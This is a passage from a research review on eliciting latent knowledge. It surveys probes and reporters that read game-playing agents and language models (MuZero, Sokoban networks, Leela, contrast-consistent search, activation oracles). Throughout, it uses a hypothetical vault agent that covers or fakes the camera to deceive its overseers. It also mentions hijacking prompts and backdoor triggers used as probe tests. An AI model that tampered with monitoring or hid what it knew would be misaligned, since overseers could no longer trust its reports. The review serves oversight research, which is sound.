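| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its calculations and in 24 of 52 afterwards. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. The study had no control group, such as players who practised on the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have just learned to expect unusual moves.

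The grandmasters' comments suggest that at least some of the ideas were unfamiliar. In one puzzle, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid because it exposes the king. One grandmaster called the plan "not natural". He found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on that concept, but found two of the four in the final test. Other comments show that players sometimes considered AlphaZero's move and then rejected it, so they may have learned more than their scores show.

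Even with these weaknesses, the study is a rare attempt to extract knowledge new to humans from a network, and it appears to have had some success. But it conveyed that knowledge through example puzzles. The concept vectors have no names, so the grandmasters had to work out what the puzzles had in common. They also had good reason to trust AlphaZero's moves, because it plays better than they do. An overseer who wants to know whether the diamond is still in the vault needs an answer about a specific case, and the agent's skill does not guarantee that the answer is honest.

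### MuZero's learned simulator

AlphaZero needs someone to supply the rules, which is impossible in most real situations. Its successor, MuZero, learns a replacement for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide it into three functions:

- s⁰ = h(observations) turns what the agent has observed into an internal state
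- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) gives move probabilities and a value for an internal state, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position

The search works much as it does in AlphaZero, but it uses g in place of the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess, shogi and Go, and set a record on a standard set of 57 Atari games.

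In outline, this is the closest match to the SmartVault among the game-playing systems, because g is a separate, learned predictor. The difference lies in what it learns to predict. During training, MuZero starts from a recorded situation, applies g to the next five actions, and adjusts all three functions to reduce the total error:

Σₖ [error in reward + error in value + error in policy]

The full formula also includes a term that keeps the parameters small. No term compares the internal state with the real one, or requires the internal state to contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent observed. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this, so that the model would not have to track irrelevant detail. By contrast, the predictor in the appendix on ELK has to regenerate the later footage from its internal state.

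### Facts that make no difference to value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what such a model may leave out. Planning methods often estimate how good a state s is by looking one step ahead:

T[v](s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, v(s′) is its value, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The average is over the actions that a given policy might take and the states that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation always gives the same result in both.

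Suppose an agent in the SmartVault earns its reward when the camera footage looks good. A plan has a 90 per cent chance of leaving the diamond safe and a 10 per cent chance of leaving a fake picture in front of the camera while a thief takes the diamond. The footage looks equally good in both cases, so both states have a value of 1. With no immediate reward, the plan's value is γ(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = γ.

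A model with the two probabilities swapped also gives γ, and so does one that merges both outcomes into a single state called "good footage". All three models are equally useful for planning, but the merged model doesn't record where the diamond is, so no reporter could recover its location from the predicted state. If the reward depended on the diamond itself, the values would be 1 and 0. The correct model would then give 0.9γ and the swapped one 0.1γ, so training could distinguish them.

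A value-equivalent model can omit such facts, but it doesn't have to. Othello-GPT represents squares that don't affect the next move, though less accurately than other squares, and MuZero might also retain more than it needs. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents the freedom to ignore irrelevant aspects of the environment as an advantage, because a model has limited capacity.

Grimm and colleagues also prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions. In an environment with n states, n independent value functions and one policy for each action are enough to leave only the true model. This fits Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent's choices reveal more about its environment when it must pursue many goals. An agent with a single goal may be designed with a separate predictor and still lack the information an overseer wants.

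### Where MuZero's model is accurate

Even for reward and value, the learned model is reliable only in some situations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studies MuZero agents trained on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It compares the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned.

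The model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour were very accurate over a few steps but became worse over longer periods. Its errors were larger on action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better behaviour that the same agents learned later.

MuZero can plan well in spite of this because of how its search chooses actions. At each step, it explores the action a with the highest score:

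Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value so far after action a, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all actions, and c controls how much the search explores. The factor p(a) favours actions the network already rates highly, which are also the ones where the model is most accurate. He and colleagues replaced p(a) with equal probabilities and estimated values by trying random actions inside the model. Planning then failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It partly worked in the pole task, but much less well than with the true simulator.

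MuZero's learned model seems better in board games, which He et al. did not test. Schrittwieser et al. found that in Go, MuZero performed as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with an exact simulator, even when each search ran about 100 times as long as in training.

Overseers may want to ask what would happen under a plan the agent would never choose. A model like MuZero's may predict this poorly because the agent has little experience of such plans. Overseers should find it easier to ask about plans the agent favours, including plans to tamper with a camera if the agent has learned to carry them out, but only if the model represents the relevant fact.

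### Turning internal states back into boards

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied what MuZero's internal states contain by adding a decoder, a network that converts an internal state back into the observation it came from. They trained the decoder together with MuZero on Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. The decoder had little effect on playing strength overall.

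In the board games, the decoded positions were accurate for familiar situations. They stayed recognisable when the model predicted several moves ahead, but became blurred after about 20 moves. The Atari pictures were worse, with moving objects often blurred. The decoder could not recover the ball in Breakout even from a state MuZero had just computed from the real screen.

Neither result establishes what an ordinary MuZero agent represents. Joint training rewards the network for keeping the information that the decoder needs, which may be part of the reason the decoded boards are clear. In Breakout, the agent probably had information about the ball even though the decoded images leave it out, since it played about as well as an agent without a decoder, and it is hard to see how it could do so without tracking the ball. The ball is more likely missing because it covers only a few pixels, so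 leaving it out barely increases the decoder's error.

The Gomoku results showed more directly that MuZero can still predict the winner correctly when it no longer represents the board coherently. Its search sometimes continued past the end of a game or placed a stone on an occupied point, and the decoded boards became blurred in these impossible positions. In one case, the search let White complete five in a row after Black had already won, but the model still predicted a win for Black. Across 500 games, its predictions of the winner remained accurate for about ten moves after the game should have ended.

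Designers can use a decoder to make a predictor retain facts that its rewards don't depend on, with little loss in performance. But the decoder only has to reproduce observations, and in the SmartVault these may not show whether the diamond is really there.

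## Planning in game-playing networks that run no search

AlphaZero and MuZero look ahead using a search that their designers built around the network, but a few other networks have learned to look ahead without one. A plan is a forecast of the agent's own moves and their effects, so an agent that plans must be able to predict something about its environment. It is less clear whether an overseer could learn anything from such an agent beyond the plan itself.

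### An agent that does better when it waits

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Sokoban levels with four boxes. The training was model-free, so no part of the network had to predict the next board. Their best network has three layers. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square, and updates a square's numbers using those of its neighbours. Before every move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers, then outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

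After a billion training steps, this agent solved 99 per cent of test levels, compared with 84 per cent for an earlier agent designed to simulate the future. It also solved considerably more levels when it had to wait at the start with the board unchanged. Guez and colleagues judge planning by an agent's behaviour, and they count this benefit from extra thinking time as one sign of it. But complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked inside the network.

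### Two facts about every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which side it will next arrive
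- whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next one will go

Each fact has five possible values, which are the four directions and "never". The correct values come from watching the rest of the game.

A small level illustrates them. The room has three columns, A to C, and three rows, 1 to 3 from the top, with walls all round. The agent is on A2, a box is on B2 and the target is C3. The quickest solution is to push the box right to C2, walk round through B1 to C1, and push the box down onto the target. Now suppose C1 is a wall. Pushing the box right would trap it on C2, with walls above it and to its right. The agent must instead go round to B1, push the box down to B3, return through A2 to A3, and push the box right onto the target.

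| Square | Open room: agent arrives from | Open room: box leaves | Wall on C1: agent arrives from | Wall on C1: box leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Never | Never | Below | Never |
| A2 | Never | Never | Right | Never |
| A3 | Never | Never | Above | Never |
| B1 | Below | Never | Left | Never |
| B2 | Left | Right | Above | Down |
| B3 | Never | Never | Left | Right |
| C1 | Left | Never | Never | Never |
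| C2 | Above | Down | Never | Never |
| C3 | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The values change as the game goes on. After the first push in the open room, for example, both entries for B2 become "never".

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read these values from the network's memory. Their smallest probe uses only the 32 activations at a given square, so it has 160 parameters (32 activations × 5 values). A larger probe uses the 3 × 3 patch centered on that square and has 1,440 parameters. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw observation of the board.

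The probes on the activations did far better than those on the observation. The larger patch helped the observation probes a lot but hardly helped the activation probes, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at that square. B2 holds a box in both of our rooms, so an observation probe given only B2 can't predict whether the box will go right or down. The activations at B2 can contain the answer because the network has brought in information from other squares.

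This baseline is easy to beat, however, because even the larger observation probe covers only nine squares. A simple rule that sends each box towards the nearest target might predict many pushes correctly. Comparing the probes with such a rule would show more clearly how much of their accuracy comes from the network's own planning.

### How the plan forms and how to change it

Bush and colleagues then read the plan after each tick. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several often grew at once. In one level, the plan at first routed a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced it. In other levels, the plan first routed two boxes to the same target, then routed one elsewhere.

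Such examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but Bush and colleagues chose them to illustrate the point. To measure the effect of time, they also held the agent still for its first five moves in 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan came to match the agent's later behaviour more and more closely.

To test whether the agent follows the decoded plan, the researchers changed the plan by adding the probe's vector for the value they wanted to a square's activations, as in the simpler edits to Othello-GPT. They used levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares along the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction that led along it. When the choice concerned the agent's own path, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer was edited.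 Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent. When the choice concerned a box's path, the edits succeeded in 56, 73 and 81 per cent of cases in the first, second and third layers, compared with 32, 31 and 4 per cent for random vectors.

The plan also became readable at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time. Together with the edits, this is strong evidence that the agent uses the plan. But unlike the edits to Othello-GPT, which changed how the model represented the board, these edits changed the agent's intended route, so they don't test whether the agent accurately represents anything outside its plan.

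### Harder levels and pacing

The levels built for those edits were simple. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network and tested it on levels that earlier versions had failed to solve. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

When the researchers edited the direction in which a box would leave its current square, the agent followed the edit in 49 per cent of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would obviously have trapped the box. In our walled room, an edit to make the agent push the box right might fail for this reason. The researchers therefore also counted a case as a success if they could redirect the box in at least one of the three other directions without trapping it, which raised the figure to 82.5 per cent. This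 pattern is indirect evidence that the network has some information about pushes it does not plan to make, although a simple rule about boxes and nearby walls could produce the same result.

Edits to the agent's own steps worked much less often, in 7 per cent of cases on average and 21 per cent on the more lenient measure. The plan seems to be mainly about the boxes, with the agent's steps following from it.

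Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why waiting helps. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. At the start of such a circle, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at the same point in other games, but it then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

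The agent has apparently learned to delay until it has a better plan. A reporter that read the plan too early would therefore find one the agent was still revising. An overseer might be able to use the delay as a sign that the plan is unfinished.

### A circuit that extends paths

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, explains much of how the network makes its plans and shows that one can read the plan without a probe. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them represent routes. One channel, for example, is strongly active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. When the researchers erased what the 59 route channels carried over from the previous move, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered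 it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks possible first and last steps next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Fixed weights between neighbouring squares extend these marks one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The weights for going straight on are stronger than those for turning.
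3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path, which erases its last few steps and allows another path to grow.
4. Where paths in different directions compete for a square, they suppress one another until the strongest remains.

To check the third step, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive. The network stopped backtracking, and its plan ran through the wall. Some channels also store pushes planned for much later, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and weights.

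The weights in the second step encode how the game works, for instance that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a transition model, a model of how each action changes the state. The agent learned it even though its training was model-free, but it covers only what the agent needs to draw and prune paths.

Activations in the route channels represent where a box could go, and their strength also determines which route the agent chooses. The researchers demonstrated this with a level that had one route of 13 steps and another of 7. When they wrote all but two squares of each route into the network's memory, the network chose the longer route. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network normally chooses short routes because it finishes building them first, so a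 strong activation doesn't mean that it has predicted a higher reward for that route.

### Looking ahead in one pass through Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a much larger network, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally searches through future positions, as AlphaZero does, but the paper tests the policy network alone, which takes a position and gives each legal move a probability in a single pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each square of the board as a token. Unlike the Sokoban agent, it trained on a planner's output, learning to match the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela.

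Players can choose many chess moves by general principles, so the researchers looked for positions that require calculation. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a smaller version of Leela could solve and those that the full network got wrong. About 22,500 remained, each with a single best line of play. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count both players' moves, so the rook move is the third.

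Researchers used patching to test whether the chess network Leela relied on a puzzle's third move when it chose the first. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a smaller network's. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered position into the original.

In the tenth layer, doing this at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Leaving aside the squares in the line and the altered square, doing it at the most influential of the remaining 61 squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In later layers, the important information had moved to the square where the first move lands.

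One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing all of the head's other 4,095 connections had a much smaller effect.

The researchers then trained a probe with a similar structure. It compares the activations h at each square y with those at the first move's destination t₁, using two learned matrices U and V:

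score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

The probe predicts that the third move will land on the square it scores highest. It was right up to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights. The random network is a weak baseline because many combinations in chess have typical follow-ups that a probe could learn, and a probe on the smaller version of Leela would be a more demanding comparison. The patching results are better evidence, since they show that the network's choice depends on information about the future move.

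The study used only puzzles that had one clear line and whose first move Leela had already found, so it doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions or whether it compares several lines.

### How far the look-ahead reaches

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Looking ahead to the seventh move means predicting four moves by the player and three replies. Probes found the seventh move's destination more often than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was low. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

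Cruz grouped puzzles by whether successive moves landed on the same square. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in some groups and almost none in others. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. The network therefore seems to have several partly specialised ways of looking ahead, so a reporter that worked on one type of position might fail on another.

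Cruz also found evidence that the network considers more than one line. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares involved in one often made the network switch to the other.

The results for the opponent's replies are harder to interpret. Probes could predict where a reply would land, but patching the activations at that square had little direct effect on the first move. The network might use this information in a way that patching misses, or it might represent the reply without relying on it much.

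### Solutions that the network finds and does not play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied what happens when Leela gets a puzzle wrong. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities, as if the later layers had added nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

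The network's look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Probes found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved, and patching gave the same pattern as before. Leela has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network preferred.

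Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. To see whether the later layers favour caution, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's move probabilities would change features of the position such as king safety. For a feature c, they calculated:

expected change = Σ (probability of move m) × (c after m − c before m)

Later layers put more weight on safety. When the researchers edited the thirteenth layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the edit raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network failed some that it had solved before.

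The training objective doesn't explain the error. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93 per cent of the search went to the correct move. A likely explanation is that the network learned to favour cautious moves, which are good in most positions, and also favours them in the rare positions where they are wrong.

This is the clearest case here of a network containing a better answer than the one it gives. But an overseer couldn't simply use the earlier layers' answers, because those layers play worse overall. In a tournament between the layers, the full network had a rating of 2268 and the layer before the last had 1670. A reporter would have to recognise when an earlier layer's answer was better than the final one.

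Language models can also plan the end of a line before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". As in Sokoban, they found a forecast of the model's own output.

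### A readable plan and a readable world model

Suppose an overseer wants to know what would happen if the agent in our walled room pushed the box right. The box would get stuck on C2. A perfect readout of the agent's plan would show that the box will go down and then right, and that the agent will never push a box off C2. The readout would show the same thing about C2 if the box could pass through safely but the agent had a better route. The plan therefore doesn't distinguish a disastrous action from an unnecessary one.

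An overseer could sometimes learn more by reading the plan early, because routes that the network later rejects can appear in its activations for a few ticks. But these routes disappear without any record of why they were rejected, and the network may never consider the action that worries the overseer.

Another possibility is to write the first part of a hypothetical route into the network's memory and see how the network continues it. The experiment with the long and short routes did something like this. This method uses the network's knowledge of the game, including knowledge that is stored in the weights and so is missing from any single set of activations. But the circuit selects a route for the agent, so it might erase the hypothetical route if that route is impossible or worse than another. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that if they stopped editing a bad plan, the agent usually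 replaced it.

An agent with a separate predictor avoids this difficulty. *pico-WAM* (2026) describes a small system for pushing a block, in which one network chooses actions and another predicts their effects. The second network takes the current internal state z and any action a, and predicts the next state:

ẑ = LN(z + MLP[z, a])

LN rescales the numbers. A linear readout then converts the predicted state into the positions of the agent and the block. An overseer can enter an action that the first network would never choose and read off its predicted effect, though the prediction may still be poor for unfamiliar actions, as it was with MuZero.

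The forgotten puzzles show that Leela's look-ahead is partly separate from its preference for safe moves, since researchers could weaken the preference and recover the solution. Leela also outputs an estimate of who will win, which can conflict with its choice of move. In the Sokoban network, the same activations represent possible routes and determine which one is chosen, so it is harder to read the network's predictions separately from its preferences.

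These studies provide little evidence about whether the agents represent facts that don't affect their actions. The Sokoban probes were trained on labels defined by the agent's later actions, and Jenner and colleagues chose changes to the board that altered Leela's move. Such methods are good at finding information that affects the agent's choice but would miss most other information. A Sokoban agent also has only one goal, so the theorem about general agents doesn't guarantee that it represents more of its environment than that goal requires. One could test whether it does by adding an object that moves predictably but never affects the reward, then probing the agent for the object's future position.

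As with AlphaZero, the whole board is in the input, so all the latent knowledge in these experiments concerns the future.

A readable plan could still be valuable in the SmartVault. If it showed that the agent was about to cover the camera, people could intervene without reading anything else from the network. A readout of where the agent will push the diamond next would be even better, and it would closely resemble the Sokoban probe for boxes. But Bush and colleagues could train that probe because they had a true record of where every box went. In the SmartVault, the record comes from the camera, which the agent could cover.

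## Attempts to build reporters that read activations

When there is no reliable record of what happened, researchers must train a reporter on some other signal. They have tried rules of logic, questions that people can answer, text with known contents, and the network's own activations.

### Searching for truth without labels

A clear yes-or-no question can't have both "yes" and "no" as its correct answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this fact as their only training signal. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and runs both through a language model. It subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and does the same for "no", so that a probe can't just detect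 which word came last. A linear probe then gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. A probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 for "yes" in the first case.

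Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. The loss stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways against the labels and kept the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to choose between the two without labels.

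The researchers then tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. At least in this case, the activations still contained the right answers when the output was wrong. The researchers knew all the answers, so the test doesn't show how the probe would do on questions that people can't answer.

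Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from other features. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the feature is present and the reverse when it is absent. The feature a probe learns therefore depends on which is easiest to find in the activations.

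To demonstrate this, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, chosen at random, and the probes reported Alice's opinion instead of the review's. (They may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.)

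In a subtler version, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion. Its examples showed Alice sorting texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which Alice got wrong because of a dislike of capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answer. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly predicted the right answer.

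These results matter for ELK because a person's beliefs usually obey the rules of logic too. Requiring consistency across "and" and "or" as well as "not" might rule out a feature like "banana", but it would not rule out the beliefs of a consistent person. Language models keep track of what characters believe, so a search for consistent answers could produce a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem. Ordinary probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, but people lack labels in the hard cases.

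### Truth directions and the wording of statements

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple statements labeled true or false. They reported that language models represent truth along a linear direction, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement works on others.

Garg compared these results with a baseline that predicted the answers only from short runs of letters and words in the statements. Its accuracy was near chance for most of the datasets, but 97 to 99 per cent for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A statement that begins "ninety-four is larger than", for instance, is usually true. The wording alone is nearly enough to predict the answer, so probes trained and tested on these statements show little about the model.

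The transfer results are much stronger. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons was right 49 per cent of the time on statements about Spanish–English translations, no better than guessing, while the published probes reached 97 per cent. With training on statements about cities, including negated ones, and testing on negated statements about translations, the classifier scored 50 per cent and the probes 96 to 99. Since the wording of the training statements doesn't help classify the test statements, the model must encode the truth of these different statements in a similar way.

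Another well-known set of probes did less well against Garg's floor. These probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal these attributes, so the scores don't show whether the model represents them.

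Even the successful transfers don't resolve the main ambiguity of ELK, which is whether a probe detects what is true or what a well-informed person would believe. Any well-informed person could judge the statements about numbers, cities and translations, so the two labels always matched, and a probe for either would have scored equally well.

### Easy questions from Alice, hard questions from Bob

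Mallen and colleagues built models that give wrong answers in a known way, to test whether a probe still finds the right answer. They fine-tuned each of eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice and to make a particular mistake if it named Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The model should answer "true" to "23 + 45 = 68" for Alice and "false" for Bob, who would accept 78.

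In the experiment closest to ELK, the researchers trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. During training, the correct answer and the model's output were nearly always the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. During testing, a probe that had learned to predict the output would repeat Bob's mistakes.

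They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The floor was 0.53, the average for probes trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, the average for probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe, a logistic regression on pairs of statements like those Burns and colleagues used, recovered 75 per cent of the gap, which implies an AUROC of about 0.79.

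Results varied a lot around the average. The same kind of probe recovered 81 per cent of the gap on addition, 49 per cent on subtraction and 40 per cent on science questions. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 per cent when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on everything.

The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers were less predictable, perhaps because the model was by then preparing its output. The researchers chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as at the best layer. Overseers could follow this rule because it doesn't require answers to hard questions.

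Most of the missing quarter seems to come from the difficulty of finding the truth in the activations, since a probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on correct answers in Bob's prompts did almost as well as the ceiling. They also tried a less ambitious method that only flags unusual cases. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on a new question. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of wrong answers.

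The result is encouraging, but the setting is easier than the SmartVault in at least two ways. The models had been fine-tuned to give correct answers whenever Alice was in the prompt, which may have made the truth easier to find than in a model never trained to state it. The data also included no one who, like a human labeller, is right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones, since Alice is right about both and Bob makes mistakes on both. A probe that had learned Bob's rule would therefore have failed in training, whereas a human simulator would pass.

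### Reading out facts about a described situation

The probes described so far evaluate statements that someone has already written. A reporter would be more useful if it produced the statements itself, which Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) attempted in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Given a text such as "Ann is a nurse. Bob is a judge", their method reads a list of facts from the activations, such as WorksAs(Ann, nurse).

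The method first uses ordinary probes to identify the people and occupations from the activations at each word. It then matches each person to a job using a "binding subspace", a set of directions in which the activations for "Ann" resemble those for "nurse" more than those for "judge" when Ann is the nurse. The reporter therefore does some of the looking up itself, as any reporter would have to for a model that stores a situation as labels attached to words.

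The training texts followed simple templates, and the researchers knew every fact in them. The probes also worked on the same facts rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. More importantly for ELK, the facts read from the activations remained faithful to the text in three situations where the model's answers contradicted it. In one, the prompt contained instructions meant to hijack the model. In another, fine-tuning had given the model a hidden trigger for wrong answers. The third exploited gender stereotypes about occupations.

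People could have found the same facts by reading the text, so these tests don't cover situations that people can't label. The method also chooses from fixed lists of people and properties. This prevents it from producing an elaborate false story, but it also means the method can't report that someone hacked the camera unless "hacked" is on the list.

### Models that answer questions about activations

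Language has no such fixed list, and several groups have trained language models to describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the main approaches and presents a new one developed at Anthropic.

Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA in 2024. It trains a language model, the reporter, to answer questions using another model's activations. The training answers come from the text that produced the activations. In one example, a user asks an assistant to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply. The reporter receives activations from this conversation and learns to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer includes the paradox.

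Karvonen and colleagues call such reporters activation oracles. They found that the oracles answer better if first trained to reconstruct text from activations. An activation oracle is the closest match yet to the reporter in ELK, since it takes an internal state and any question in English and returns an answer. But its training labels cover only what researchers can establish from the source text, so they have to hope that it generalises to anything else.

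Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and report that rewording a question could change an oracle's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The oracles also gave confident answers that had nothing to do with the activations. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Some oracles trained for a long time to reconstruct text ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead.

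These oracles trained on a single narrow set of questions, and better training would probably help. A more basic problem is that a question can suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, a fluent reporter can give a plausible reply without using much information from the activations.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

The natural language autoencoder avoids both labels and questions. It has two parts, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the average squared error:

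‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. Training doesn't require anyone to know what the activation means, because the reconstruction is compared with the activation itself.

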